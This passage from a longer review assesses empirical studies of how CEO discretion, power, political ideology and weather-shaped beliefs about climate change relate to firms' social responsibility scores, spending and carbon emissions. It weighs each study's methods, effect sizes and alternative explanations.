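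Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small. If CEOs' orientations had no influence where discretion is absent, one might expect a figure well below 27% in the more constrained groups. This may be partly because Wernicke and colleagues had already excluded highly regulated industries such as financial services, where CEOs presumably have the least discretion. The drift in firms' scores described in the previous section could also raise the figure in both groups. Slack may matter more for safety spending than for CSR scores, since a firm can get a good score without spending much.

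Discretion also varies between countries. In *How national systems differ in their constraints on corporate executives*, Crossland and Hambrick (2007) argued that a country's values, usual ownership patterns and board arrangements limit what CEOs can do. They tested this on matched samples of firms in three countries over 15 years, then extended the work to 15 countries in *Differences in managerial discretion across countries* (2011). CEOs accounted for more of the variation in performance in high-discretion countries such as the United States than in low-discretion ones such as Japan.

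Executives in the United States had the most discretion of those in the 15 countries, and executives in Sweden came sixth. Discretion tended to be lower in countries with more collectivist norms, less tolerance for uncertainty, less flexible employment and more concentrated ownership. Fifteen countries are too few to show how much each factor matters separately. Still, the association with concentrated ownership gives reason to doubt that the CEO of a closely held firm is always freer than the CEO of a firm with thousands of shareholders.

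### Powerful CEOs and extreme results

CEOs in the same industry also differ in how easily they can overrule their colleagues. Adams and colleagues argue that a firm's results should vary more when its CEO has more power, because other executives' opinions then do less to offset the CEO's mistakes. They build on models by Sah and Stiglitz in which people make errors of judgement and a group's decision is a compromise between its members' views.

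A simple version of the argument is that $n$ executives each form an opinion about the right budget and settle on the average. If their errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the error in the group's decision has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

On this measure, four executives with equal influence would therefore make errors half as large as those of one executive deciding alone. The benefit shrinks if they tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if the CEO hired people who agree with her.

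Adams and colleagues studied 336 listed firms from the 1998 Fortune 500, using data from 1992 to 1999. They used three signs that a CEO was powerful: being a founder of the firm, being the only executive on its board, and holding several top titles, such as chairman and president. They then measured how far each firm's monthly share returns differed, in either direction, from what the whole market's movement would predict.

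The typical deviation was about 18.5% larger in firms whose CEO was a founder and 4.6% larger where the CEO was the only executive on the board. Whether the CEO held several titles made no clear difference. Founder-led firms' returns also varied about 22% more over time. Whether the CEO helped choose new directors had no detectable effect. Adams and colleagues suggest that a CEO's power over the other executives may matter more for variability than power over the board.

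They also divided the industries by discretion, using Hambrick and Abrahamson's ratings. All three signs of power were associated with more variable returns in high-discretion industries, but none of the associations was statistically significant in low-discretion industries. This supports the theory better than the split in CSR scores does, because it suggests that a CEO's power over colleagues matters only if the industry leaves the firm a choice.

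The results might still reflect other differences between firms. Adams and colleagues controlled for firms' size, age and debt and for the CEO's shareholding, so founders' large shareholdings alone do not explain the result. But founder status changed in only about 1% of firm-years (one year of data on one firm), so the results come mostly from comparing founder-led firms with other firms, and rarely from comparing the same firm before and after its founder left.

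Volatile results might also lead firms to give their CEOs more power. To address this, Adams and colleagues used the number of founders a firm had and whether they had died before 1992. Both affect whether a founder is CEO, but recent performance could not have changed either. The estimated effect of a founder CEO on the variability of returns became about four times as large. They take this as evidence that reverse causation had, if anything, hidden part of the effect. An increase that large could also mean that firms with dead founders differ from other firms in ways the controls missed.

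Founder-led firms had somewhat higher profits and market values on average, and firms with powerful CEOs had both the best and the worst share returns. Learning that a CEO is powerful should therefore make us less sure what the firm will do, and gives us more reason to find out what the CEO believes. Share returns are an indirect measure of conduct, though, and Adams and colleagues did not test whether budgets vary more under founders.

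### Private and listed firms in Sweden

Almost all research on the CEO effect covers listed firms, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, because private firms in most countries do not have to publish reliable accounts. In Sweden, both kinds of firm report their finances to the government. In *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?*, Quigley, Chirico and Baù (2021) combined these reports with official employment records that identified each firm's CEO. They studied 1,501 private and 178 listed firms, all with at least 250 employees, between 1997 and 2013.

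They saw reasons to expect either result. Several would make the CEO effect smaller in private firms. The head of a private firm often has much of her own wealth tied up in it, which encourages caution, whereas stock options reward the head of a listed firm for taking risks. Private firms also tend to have less capital and to pay more when they borrow. They may also have a few powerful owners. A family that owns most of a firm can quickly stop a hired CEO's plan if it dislikes it, while thousands of small shareholders would find it hard to organise resistance. Finally, CEOs of private firms may prefer the status quo.

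The CEO of a private firm doesn't have to explain quarterly profits to stock analysts, so she can more easily approve an investment that will take ten years to pay off. She also faces fewer disclosure rules and less formal board oversight, and can change course faster. Some firms stay private to keep this freedom. In a survey of finance chiefs by Brau and Fawcett (2006), the leading motive for staying private was "to preserve decision-making control and ownership".

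Quigley and colleagues estimated the CEO effect on return on assets with a multilevel model, one of the methods in the previous section. The estimated effect was 23.8% for private firms and 16.6% for listed firms. Because the two groups differed in size and profitability, they also matched 174 private firms with 174 listed firms in the same industries that had similar average assets and profitability. The gap was wider in the matched sample, with an effect of 27.6% for private firms and 16.4% for listed firms.

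| Source of variation in return on assets | Private, full sample | Listed, full sample | Private, matched | Listed, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 23.8% | 16.6% | 27.6% | 16.4% |
| Firm | 27.4% | 45.4% | 22.5% | 46.9% |
| Industry | 3.7% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Year | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Unexplained | 44.5% | 33.2% | 44.5% | 33.4% |

CEOs also differed more in absolute terms in private firms than in listed ones. The standard deviation between CEOs, calculated as the square root of the estimated variance, was about 6.7 percentage points of return on assets in private firms and 5.0 in listed ones. The larger percentage alone would not show this, because it also depends on how much other variation there was.

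Quigley and colleagues also found a larger CEO effect in private firms on three other financial measures, including operating profit, where it was 18.9% in private firms and 10.9% in listed ones. Among large firms, the size of the gap depended on how they defined "large". The CEO effect was 23.5% in private firms and 20.6% in listed ones among firms with above-median assets, but 23.9% and 14.3% among firms with an above-median number of employees.

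Quigley and colleagues think the CEOs of private firms may have more discretion, but they could not rule out the alternative explanation that these CEOs vary more in ability. They also found that private firms had less slack than listed firms and much more debt relative to equity, both of which should have reduced discretion by Hambrick and Finkelstein's reasoning. If private firms' CEOs did have more discretion, it probably came from something other than spare money, perhaps the lack of outside scrutiny, which Quigley and colleagues did not measure.

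Luck may also explain part of the gap. Profits in private firms were more erratic, and if private firms also have longer runs of good and bad years, the model's estimate of their CEOs' influence will include some of those runs. The gap is also in profit, which a CEO could change considerably without changing the safety budget.

### Private, founder-led and founder-controlled firms

People often confuse private, founder-led and founder-controlled firms. A firm is private if its shares do not trade on a stock exchange, which affects how much it has to disclose and who can put pressure on it. A firm is founder-led if a founder is CEO, and founder-controlled if a founder has enough votes to choose the board, and through the board to choose or dismiss the CEO.

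A firm can be private, run by its founder or controlled by its founder without being the other two. A founder may run a private firm after selling most of the votes to investors, who can then dismiss him. Another may run a listed firm and be almost impossible to remove. If he owns 20 of its 100 shares, and his shares carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, he has 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%. A third founder may retire and hire a CEO to run his private firm but keep most of the votes. That CEO may have less discretion than the head of a listed company, because the founder can overrule her. Knowing that an AI developer is private is therefore not enough to tell how freely its CEO can act.

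*How do CEOs see their Roles?* (Mullins and Schoar, 2015) found differences of this kind in a survey of about 800 CEOs of large private and listed firms in 22 emerging economies. It distinguished founders, relatives of founders, hired CEOs of family firms and hired CEOs of other firms. Founders were more likely than other CEOs to chair the board and to name its directors. They were less likely to feel accountable to shareholders or to consult large shareholders before a major investment, but more likely than hired CEOs to consult their banks.

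Of the four groups, hired CEOs of family firms had the least formal power. They were the least likely to chair the board or name directors. Like the hired CEOs of other firms, they saw change as their job, but they had less scope to replace the top managers they inherited. Quigley and colleagues' argument about concentrated owners applies most directly to CEOs like these, and much less to a founder who is the concentrated owner.

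Despite their power, founders were 26% more likely than hired CEOs to describe their role as maintaining the firm's strategies and values instead of changing them. This fits Hambrick and Finkelstein's warning that freedom doesn't guarantee change. But a founder may be maintaining a strategy that she chose herself and that no rival shares. Her firm would then look stable from year to year, even though her beliefs had shaped it more than any later CEO's would. The finding relies on CEOs' own descriptions of their role, and founders in richer countries may see theirs differently.

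Most of the statistical evidence also leaves out founders who have never handed over the job. Quigley and colleagues removed every firm that had only one CEO during their study period, so their Swedish results exclude any founder who ran her firm from 1997 to 2013. Wernicke and colleagues included only CEOs who took over during the years they studied, which excludes the same kind of founder. Adams and colleagues included such founders but had to compare different firms, because each founder's firm had no other CEO for comparison.

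## Political ideology and spending on social responsibility

Executives with discretion can act on their values, but few will tell researchers what those values are. In the United States, researchers can look up executives' political donations instead, because the Federal Election Commission publishes the names of people who give more than $200 to federal candidates or parties. Several research teams have used these records to test whether liberal (left-leaning) CEOs do more for corporate social responsibility (CSR) than conservative ones.

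Researchers expect liberal and conservative CEOs to spend differently on social responsibility because the two groups tend to differ on whom a firm should serve. Campayo-Sanchez, Sharma and colleagues (2024) explain in *If the wind blows, adjust your sail* that conservative CEOs often think a firm's main purpose is to serve its owners' financial interests, so they regard social spending as outside their job. Liberal CEOs tend to value equality and shared responsibility more, and to see such spending as morally necessary. Bayat and Goergen (2025) similarly argue that ideology determines how CEOs rank the interests of shareholders and employees.

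On this account, ideology is mainly a value, because it concerns whose gains and losses count. But it also includes ideas about how to bring about a good society, which are partly beliefs. A liberal CEO's donation record doesn't show whether she gives money to local schools because she cares about the pupils or because she expects the gift to attract better staff.

### From donations to a score

In *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013) measured an executive's ideology by averaging the Democratic share of four things: the number of donations, the dollars given, the recipients, and the years with any donations. The score runs from 0 (most conservative) to 1 (most liberal).

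Suppose an executive makes eight donations of $500 to three Democratic candidates and two donations of $2,000 to one Republican. She donates in four years, and in three of them she gives to Democrats. Democrats therefore account for 80% of her donations, 50% of her dollars, 75% of her years of giving and 75% of her recipients. Her score is the average of these four shares, 0.70.

Di Giuli and Kostovetsky (2014), in *Are red or blue companies more likely to go green?*, counted only dollars, so they would give the same executive 0.50. Their 2012 draft, which describes the method in detail, shows that they also gave 0.50 to anyone with no donations on record, about 30% of the CEOs, directors and founders they looked up. A centrist, a person who supports both parties and a committed partisan who never gives money would therefore all get the same score. Their results held when they left out the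 CEOs who had not donated, which suggests that scoring non-donors at 0.50 did not produce the results.

Party affiliation is also an imprecise measure of views about business. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky cite a 2007 survey in which 96% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans thought Congress should ensure that companies address social issues. And a single scale can't represent an executive who is liberal on social questions but wants government to leave markets alone.

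Executives might also donate to politicians for strategic reasons. The head of a solar panel maker may donate to Democrats because they favour solar subsidies, whatever she thinks of their other policies. Chin and colleagues used only donations from the ten years before each person became CEO, so the demands of that job cannot have influenced them, though those of an earlier job at the same firm could have.

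Di Giuli and Kostovetsky point out that most managers donate far less than the law allows, and nearly all of it to one party, whereas firms' own political action committees usually hedge by giving to both. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky also looked at share prices on the day after the elections of 2000, 2002 and 2004, in which Republicans did better than investors had expected. If executives backed the party that was good for their firms, firms with Republican executives should have gained most. Firms with low CSR scores did gain, but the correlation between a firm's political leaning and its gain was only −0.01. Strategic giving therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the association between donations and CSR.

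### Power and bad years

Chin and colleagues studied 249 CEOs and found support for three hypotheses. Firms with liberal CEOs made greater advances in corporate social responsibility (CSR) than firms with conservative ones. This difference was larger when the CEO had more power, and ideology was only weakly associated with CSR where CEOs had less power than their boards. Liberal CEOs also kept up CSR after poor financial results, while conservative CEOs pursued it only as results allowed.

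The result on power fits the theory of managerial discretion, and other research supports it. *CEO ideology as an element of the corporate opportunity structure* (Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick, 2014) used donations to study social activism aimed at companies, and found that a CEO's ideology influenced the likelihood of activism more when the CEO was powerful.

However, *CEO power and corporate social responsibility* (2019), which covers 1,574 US firms over 23 years, reports that firms with more powerful CEOs engaged in less CSR. The two findings may be compatible. The average CEO in Di Giuli and Kostovetsky's data gave 59% of their political donations to Republicans, so if power lets CEOs follow their own preferences, giving the average CEO more power might well reduce CSR.

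The third finding is the most relevant to precaution. Social Science Space's *Left, Right and CSR* (2013) quotes Chin and colleagues' description of conservative CEOs as "fair weather supporters", who promote CSR when they think they can spare the resources and cut back in poor times. Liberal CEOs' support depended less on their firms' results. Two firms might therefore have similar programmes in good years and very different ones after a bad year. A chemical plant's valves are just as likely to leak in a bad year, so a firm's average spending over several good years would be a poor guide to how well it protects its neighbours.

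Liberal CEOs' commitment to CSR depends less on how well the firm is doing financially, which Chin and colleagues interpret as values prevailing over circumstances. But a CEO who believes that CSR is profitable in the long run also has a reason to continue it through a bad year, much as a firm might continue its research. The pattern therefore doesn't show whether the commitment comes from a value or from a belief that CSR is profitable.

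### How large the difference is

Di Giuli and Kostovetsky studied a much larger group, the 3,000 biggest listed US companies, from 2003 to 2009. They used KLD's ratings of strengths and concerns but dropped items that depend directly on who runs the firm, such as a point for having a CEO who is a woman or a member of a minority, because such CEOs are more often Democrats.

A firm whose CEO had given only to Democrats scored 0.154 standard deviations higher than one whose CEO had given only to Republicans, after allowing for industry, size, profitability, headquarters state and other characteristics. If scores followed a bell curve, that difference would move a firm from the middle of the ranking to about the 56th percentile.

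The politics of people other than the CEO mattered at least as much. Firms where Democrats made up 75% of the independent directors scored about 0.17 standard deviations higher on social responsibility than firms where they made up 25%. Firms scored 0.11 standard deviations higher if their home state gave the Democratic presidential candidate 60% of its vote instead of 50%. The difference for founders who were no longer CEO was 0.125, but Di Giuli and Kostovetsky had donation data for few of them, and it was not statistically significant.

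CEOs' political ideology explains less of the variation in CSR than these figures may suggest, because most CEOs are not at opposite ends of the scale. The donation score had a standard deviation of 0.32 across CEOs. A difference of that size goes with a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations in CSR (0.154 × 0.32), which when squared gives roughly a quarter of 1% of the variation in CSR scores. Estimates of the whole CEO effect on CSR ran from 6.8% to 29.8%. The gap is probably partly because donations measure ideology badly, partly because CEOs differ mostly in other ways that matter for CSR, and partly because the estimates of the whole effect are too high.

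### From ratings to dollars

KLD's analysts gave each item a one or a zero, so a CSR score doesn't measure how much a firm spent. A firm that spent $1 million on a health and safety programme and a firm that spent $100 million could each receive one point. The point for safety counted as much as the point for supporting housing or for generous retirement benefits. A firm with a strong safety programme and a fine for safety violations could have a net score of zero on those two items, the same as a firm with neither.

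The total score also does not show which kinds of conduct changed. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky found that CEOs' donations were significantly related to scores for diversity and the environment, but not to those for employee relations, which include health and safety at work, or for products, which include product safety. Scores for single areas are noisier than the total, so the study may have missed a relationship. Still, the positive result for CSR as a whole does not establish that liberal CEOs spend more on safety.

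Rating agencies also disagree about which firms are responsible. Chatterji, Durand, Levine and Touboul (2016) compared six established agencies and found little agreement, even after adjusting for their different definitions of CSR. One agency might give a firm a high score for its published safety policy while another gives it a low score for its accident record. A study using the first agency's scores could then find that a liberal CEO improved the firm's conduct, while a study using the second's finds no change. Wernicke and colleagues got nearly the same overall CEO effect from two agencies' ratings, but CEOs can account for 30% of the variation in both sets of ratings even if the agencies rank the firms differently.

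Few firms publish what they spend on CSR, so Di Giuli and Kostovetsky inferred it from overheads (selling, general and administrative expenses). They found that a CSR score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6.4% higher overheads. They also measured each firm's political environment by combining the donations of its CEO, independent directors and founders with its home state's vote. Firms two standard deviations toward the Democratic side scored 0.4 standard deviations higher on CSR than firms two standard deviations toward the Republican side.

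| Step in the calculation | Average firm | Average S&P 500 firm |
|---|---|---|
| Overheads in a year | $689 million | $3,140 million |
| 6.4% of overheads, for one standard deviation of CSR | $44 million | $201 million |
| Very Democratic or very Republican environment (0.4) | $18 million | $80 million |
| CEO's donations alone (0.154) | $7 million | $31 million |

The third row matches the published estimates of about $20 million and $80 million a year, or roughly 10% of net income. The last row applies the same conversion to the CEO alone, which Di Giuli and Kostovetsky did not do. The result is about 1% of a firm's overheads.

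Even these figures may be too high for typical firms, because few lie two standard deviations from the average in either direction. The gap between a firm at the 90th percentile of political leaning and one at the 10th is about 2.6 standard deviations instead of four, which reduces the $18 million to about $11 million. The S&P 500 figure is also less reliable because, when Di Giuli and Kostovetsky divided firms into five groups by size, political leaning was significantly related to CSR in every group except the one with the largest firms, where many S&P 500 companies belong. Political leaning mattered most for medium-sized firms. They suggest that personal preferences "break the tie" at these firms because CSR clearly pays for very large, visible firms and clearly doesn't for small ones.

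The conversion could also be too high or too low because it relies on an association. A firm with a big head office may have both high overheads and enough staff to run programmes that earn points. But overheads exclude the direct cost of making products and capital spending, such as better valves at a chemical plant, so this method would miss both.

### What shareholders lost

Di Giuli and Kostovetsky tested whether the extra spending paid for itself, because CEOs of any ideology would have reason to pursue CSR if it raised profits. They used data on S&P 500 firms from 1991 to 2009. When a firm gained one KLD strength, its shares returned about 1.2% less over the following year. For the average firm in the sample, worth $17 billion, that is about $200 million. Changes in KLD concerns had no similar effect.

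Return on assets also fell after firms added strengths, and revenue did not grow faster. The fall in returns is hard to interpret because managers may see a decline coming and start a programme to offset it. The share-price result depends on the assumption that investors learn about new programmes late, from the ratings. Campayo-Sanchez and colleagues report that most studies of tourism and hospitality firms find instead that CSR raises share prices, although some find that it lowers them.

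The losses, if real, support the idea that values influenced the spending, because it did not earn back its cost. They don't show that CEOs were indulging themselves with other people's money. If they were, ideology should matter less for CEOs who own a lot of their firm's shares, since they would bear more of the cost. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky found a slight difference in that direction, but it was not statistically significant.

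### Whether liberal CEOs cause the difference

Firms that already do a lot for society may prefer to hire liberal CEOs. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky tested this by checking whether a firm's CSR score predicted the donation record of the next CEO it hired from outside. It did not, which is some evidence against such a preference. However, a board could still choose a candidate for plans that her donations don't reveal.

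The study also used the politics of the state where a firm's founder went to college. Founders who studied in Democratic states are more likely to be Democrats and to start their firms there, but presumably did not choose a college with a future firm's CSR in mind. With this approach, a Democratic environment still raised CSR scores overall. The estimate for the CEO's own donations was positive but not statistically significant. The founder's college could affect the founders, the board, the workforce and the location, so the test cannot show which of them made the difference.

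When Di Giuli and Kostovetsky compared each firm with itself over time, all the estimates stayed positive, but only the one for independent directors was significant even at the weak 10% level. CSR scores change slowly and seven years is a short time, so this comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the clearest results come from comparing different firms, and selection that donation records don't reveal could bias those results.

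### Employees and owners

Two other studies found no direct effect of CEO ideology. Gupta, Nadkarni and Mariam (2019) report that CEOs' politics did not predict advances in CSR in a study by Petrenko and colleagues (2016), which found instead that narcissistic CEOs used CSR to promote themselves. The other study, *Red, blue, and purple firms* (Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick, 2017), examined employees' ideology as well as CEOs'.

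Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick measured the ideology of Fortune 500 firms from their employees' political donations. Firms with liberal employees made greater advances in corporate social responsibility (CSR). The relationship was stronger where CSR was rare in the industry, where the work relied heavily on skilled people, and where the CEO had been at the firm for a long time. Skilled employees are expensive to replace, so managers may have a reason to listen to them. A long-serving CEO may share the employees' outlook or have learned to defer to it.

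If liberal firms tend to appoint liberal CEOs, employees' influence will look like the CEO's in a study that measures only the CEO's donations. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky's data also suggest that employees matter. They left employees' donations out of their main measure because the records often did not identify the employer clearly. When they added donations from employees and from firms' political action committees, the link with CSR became stronger.

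Owners may have a similar influence. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) found that firms reduced their carbon emissions when environmentally oriented public pension funds held more of their shares. They found no sign that the funds had put forward more shareholder proposals or voted against more directors, so managers may have adjusted to what they thought their owners wanted without being pushed. Unlike CSR scores, emissions measure something a firm physically does, but they still don't measure what it spent.

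Shareholders also respond to politics. Gormley, Jha and Wang, in *The Politicization of Social Responsibility*, found that institutional investors' support for environmental and social proposals was 10 percentage points lower when a state was led by Republicans than when the same state was led by Democrats. A liberal CEO in a Republican-led state might spend less on CSR than her values would suggest, because her large shareholders are less willing to back it.

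### Who is president

The effect of a CEO's ideology may also depend on the president's party. Jeong and Kim (2019), in *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility*, counted responsible and irresponsible conduct separately across 3,136 firm-years for 751 US CEOs. Firms with liberal CEOs showed more responsible conduct and less irresponsible conduct. The link between CEOs' liberalism and responsible conduct was weaker under Democratic presidents, but the president's party made no significant difference to the link with irresponsible conduct.

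A liberal CEO may feel less need to act when she thinks the government is dealing with social problems. If so, CSR spending depends on what a CEO expects others to do as well as on her values. However, ScienceBlog's *Disagreeing with U.S. president leads CEOs to invest more in social responsibility* gives the study period as 1994 to 2005, and the presidency changed party only once in that time, when George W. Bush succeeded Bill Clinton in 2001. Anything else that changed around then could explain the result, including KLD's expansion of its coverage from roughly the 500 largest companies to 3,000 in 2003.

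Other researchers predict that political disagreement will make CEOs more cautious with money. Campayo-Sanchez and colleagues describe a study by Semadeni and colleagues (2022), which found that CEOs who differed ideologically from the governing party cut research spending and retained more earnings, apparently because they saw the government as a threat. Campayo-Sanchez and colleagues applied this idea to US hotel companies from 1998 to 2022. The further a CEO's ideology was from the national political climate, the less the company's share price gained from its CSR announcements.

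They suppose the gains were smaller because these CEOs put less money into CSR, so investors paid less attention. But they measured share prices, not spending, and investors may instead have doubted that a programme would succeed in an unfriendly political climate. The finding therefore doesn't contradict Jeong and Kim, who looked at the amount of CSR that firms did.

### Personality

Gupta, Nadkarni and Mariam suggested that findings about CEO ideology conflict because some CEOs are better at turning their preferences into policy. They expected narcissism and extraversion to help, because narcissists overestimate their own influence and push ahead despite objections, and extraverts are good at persuading colleagues.

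They tested this on 302 CEOs of Fortune 500 firms between 2001 and 2008. Students who did not know the hypotheses watched short videos of each CEO, edited to remove company names and logos. Three rated the CEO's narcissism and three others rated extraversion. Ideology had the expected main effects, with liberal CEOs doing more CSR and conservative CEOs laying off more workers.

Extraversion strengthened the effects of ideology on both CSR and layoffs. Among liberal CEOs, those high in extraversion had CSR scores 1.04 points higher than those low in it, nearly one standard deviation. Conservative extraverts laid off about 714 more employees a year than conservative introverts. Narcissism strengthened the effect on CSR about half as much as extraversion did. It made no significant difference to layoffs, which seldom bring the admiration narcissists want.

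The theory is plausible, and a second study supports part of it. Gupta, Nadkarni and Mariam gave 333 marketing professionals the same imaginary job with the same authority. The more narcissistic professionals chose actions that assumed they had more freedom, and the more extraverted described themselves as better at winning support for an idea. But the effects among CEOs look implausibly large. An effect of a full standard deviation is more than six times the difference that Di Giuli and Kostovetsky found between wholly Democratic and wholly Republican donors. The samples and controls differ, but large estimates for combinations of traits often shrink when researchers repeat a study. Personality can't yet explain the studies that found no effect, because nobody has shown that the CEOs in them were unusually introverted or modest.

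### Newer measures of values

Much of the evidence on donations comes from large US companies and KLD ratings before 2010. The studies overlap in their firms, years and ratings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be. KLD's ratings also changed after other companies took it over in 2009 and 2010, so it is hard to extend the same tests to later years.

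Li, Tosun and Eshraghi built an index of the values of S&P 500 CEOs from observable behavioural and psychological characteristics, and compared it with ratings of environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance over ten years. Firms whose CEOs scored one standard deviation higher on the index had ESG scores about 2% higher, for example 51 rather than 50 out of 100. Heubeck (2025) explains in *Sustainable by Ideology* that ESG ratings cover governance as well as environmental and social conduct. Part of that difference may therefore have nothing to do with people outside the firm.

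## Beliefs about climate change and environmental investment

Research on climate change bears more directly on executives' beliefs than research on political donations, because people disagree about whether the danger is real. Zhang (2023), in *The Effect of CEO Climate Awareness on Corporate Emissions*, cites a 2021 survey in which 28% of American adults did not believe global warming was happening and 43% did not believe human activity was the main cause. She expected executives to disagree too, and their beliefs to affect how much their firms emit.

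Unlike a leaking valve, climate change does almost all of its harm to people outside the firm. Suppose a cement maker could cut its emissions by 100,000 tonnes a year for $50 a tonne, or $5 million. If each tonne does $100 of damage around the world, the cut prevents $10 million of damage, but perhaps only a hundred-thousandth of that, $100, would have fallen on the cement maker. A CEO who counts only the firm's losses won't spend $5 million to save $100, and she still wouldn't if new research convinced her that climate change was twice as harmful, because the firm would save only $200.

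The CEO would make the cut if she expected a carbon tax of $60 a tonne, because the cut would then save the firm $6 million. So a belief about climate change should affect spending mainly when the CEO cares about people outside the firm, or when she expects governments, customers or investors to make the firm pay for its emissions.

### Belief, attention and exposure

The most direct way to find out what executives believe about climate change is to ask them, ideally before they set their budgets. Researchers can also count how often a CEO mentions climate change in shareholder letters or on earnings calls, where managers answer analysts' questions each quarter. This measures attention rather than belief, and she may mention it mostly because analysts ask. Exposure to a heatwave is another indirect measure, since it might change what a CEO believes, but two people can draw opposite conclusions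 from the same heatwave. Opinion surveys of the county around a firm record the beliefs of its neighbours rather than its CEO, and the firm may respond to its neighbours whatever its CEO thinks.

Two studies of CEOs and carbon emissions use exposure to weather as a proxy for beliefs about climate change. Floods hit Democrats and Republicans alike, so exposure should depend less on political ideology than a stated opinion would. But neither study asked the CEOs what they believed.

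### Weather at college

Zhang started from evidence that people form lasting opinions at around college age. For 737 CEOs of 532 listed US firms, she looked up whether floods, hurricanes, heat, drought, wildfires or coastal events had caused economic damage in the county of the CEO's college while the CEO was a student there. She then compared the firms' carbon intensity up to 2020, measured as the tonnes of greenhouse gas a firm emits directly for each $1 million of revenue. Her model gave each firm its own constant, so the comparison was mainly between CEOs of the same firm.

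Carbon intensity was 49.7 tonnes lower under CEOs who had been exposed to such weather, about a third of the average of 146. However, 76.5% of the CEOs had been exposed, so the result depends heavily on the minority who had not. In the full sample, exposure was also not significantly associated with emissions growth or with the logarithm of total emissions. The logarithm reflects percentage differences, so it should have been lower if exposed CEOs generally cut emissions by a similar percentage.

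If disasters influence CEOs by changing their beliefs about climate change, rather than simply by making them more cautious, it should matter a great deal whether CEOs connect the disasters with climate change. Zhang found that exposure was associated with lower carbon intensity only among CEOs who started college in or after 1980, when information about global warming was becoming available. Heat, drought and wildfire were clearly associated with lower intensity, but floods, hurricanes and coastal events, which people were less likely to connect with "global warming", were not.

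Among CEOs who started college between 1975 and 1995, those who had lived through a destructive winter ran firms with higher carbon intensity. Zhang suggests they took the cold as evidence against global warming. This would be a good example of Hambrick and Mason's interpretation stage. The result also fits a change in belief better than a change in general caution, since a destructive winter should make people cautious too.

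The 1980 cut-off is rather early, though. By Zhang's own account, hardly any books mentioned global warming or climate change before the mid-1980s. In the earliest poll she found, from July 1986, only 39% of the public had heard of the greenhouse effect. Most students who started college in 1980 had graduated by then.

Some of the estimates also seem too large. The difference in carbon intensity between firms whose CEOs had experienced heat, drought or wildfire and firms whose CEOs had experienced a destructive winter was 223 tonnes, about one and a half times the average firm's intensity. Among CEOs who started college in 1980 or later, exposure was associated with about 51% lower total emissions. It is hard to believe that a drought during someone's student days could halve a large company's emissions decades later.

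Selection could also explain some of the association. Zhang looked at 51 changes of CEO that followed a death, an illness or a retirement, and found a larger association than in the full sample. But the outgoing and incoming CEOs differed in whether they had been exposed in only 19 of these cases, and estimates from so few cases can easily be too large. Boards also chose the 51 successors, and a board that wanted to cut emissions might pick someone who worried about the climate. If bad weather at college makes people worry about the climate, exposed CEOs would then tend to go to firms that already planned to cut emissions.

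Graduates often stay near their college, so a firm may have been hit by the same kind of weather as its CEO. When Zhang controlled for anything that affected all firms headquartered in the same state in the same year, the difference in intensity grew from 50 to 69 tonnes. Local events therefore do not seem to explain the result.

### Weather in the CEO's home town

Wang, Gonzalez and Sila, in *Actions after Experiences*, deal better with the problem of selection because they use weather that occurred after the CEO's appointment. They studied 434 CEOs of 325 listed US firms between 2003 and 2022. They counted extreme days, when the temperature rose above 30°C or fell below 0°C, in the county where each CEO was born, and subtracted the average for the CEO's childhood. If a county had 60 extreme days a year in the CEO's childhood and has 84 now, the difference is 24 a year, or two a month.

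A board can't choose a CEO based on future weather. Most of the firm's customers and employees also live elsewhere, so they don't experience the same change. Wang and colleagues found that one more extreme day a month was associated with 40 grams less carbon dioxide per dollar of revenue when they compared each firm with itself over time, and 71 grams less when they compared firms in the same industry. These are about 9% and 15% of the average, which was 468 grams.

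Wang and colleagues' result held when they excluded CEOs who worked in their home counties, and when they controlled for disasters in childhood, which other researchers have linked to executives' appetite for risk. Changes in the weather at a firm's headquarters had no detectable effect, which suggests that warm weather in the CEO's home county matters more. This conflicts somewhat with Garel and Petit-Romec (2022), who found that firms cut emissions after abnormally hot weather near their headquarters.

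Their estimates can't describe a typical firm. A few very heavy emitters raise the average to 468 grams per dollar, while the median firm emitted only 44. A reduction of 40 grams would eliminate nearly all of the median firm's emissions, and a reduction of 71 grams would be impossible. Each extra extreme day a month went with a fall of 1.65 million tonnes in total emissions, but the median firm emitted only 1.01 million tonnes. The results probably come from a small number of heavy emitters, whose emissions might have fallen for other reasons. The same worry applies to Zhang's estimate, since 50 tonnes per $1 million is 50 grams per dollar.

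The results for cold days are also puzzling. Firms emitted less when their CEOs' home towns had more freezing days than in the past, although this estimate was less certain than the one for hot days. Wang and colleagues argue that most people now take extreme cold as a sign of climate change. That could be compatible with the opposite result for winters in the 1970s and 1980s, when the public understood climate change differently. But most home towns had fewer freezing days than before, so the estimate implies that emissions were higher where the CEO's home town had lost the most freezing days, even though that loss is itself an obvious sign of warming.

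### Whether the weather changed anyone's mind

Wang and colleagues used surveys of public opinion in US counties to check that extreme days affect beliefs. Where extreme days had increased more, residents were more likely to discuss global warming, to believe that it was affecting the weather and to support regulating carbon dioxide. All three associations were statistically significant but tiny. In the largest, each extra extreme day was associated with a rise of 0.013 percentage points in the share of people who thought global warming was affecting the weather. At that rate, twelve more extreme days a year would raise the share by about 0.16 points, or roughly one resident in 640.

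A similar increase in a CEO's home town supposedly lowers her firm's carbon intensity by 9% to 15%. Most CEOs no longer live in their home towns, so they have less reason than other people to respond to the weather there, though they might still be far more responsive. The survey results are therefore better evidence that weather changes beliefs slightly than that beliefs explain the fall in emissions.

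Wang and colleagues also asked where the association was strongest. This table shows the reduction in grams per dollar for one more extreme day a month. The standard error, which measures the likely error due to chance, is in brackets.

| Weaker outside pressure or stronger CEO | Reduction | Stronger outside pressure or weaker CEO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 analysts follow the firm | 143 (48) | 20 or more analysts | 24 (25) |
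| Not in a climate change share index | 82 (34) | In the index | 5 (10) |
| No environmental committee | 85 (39) | Has an environmental committee | 45 (50) |
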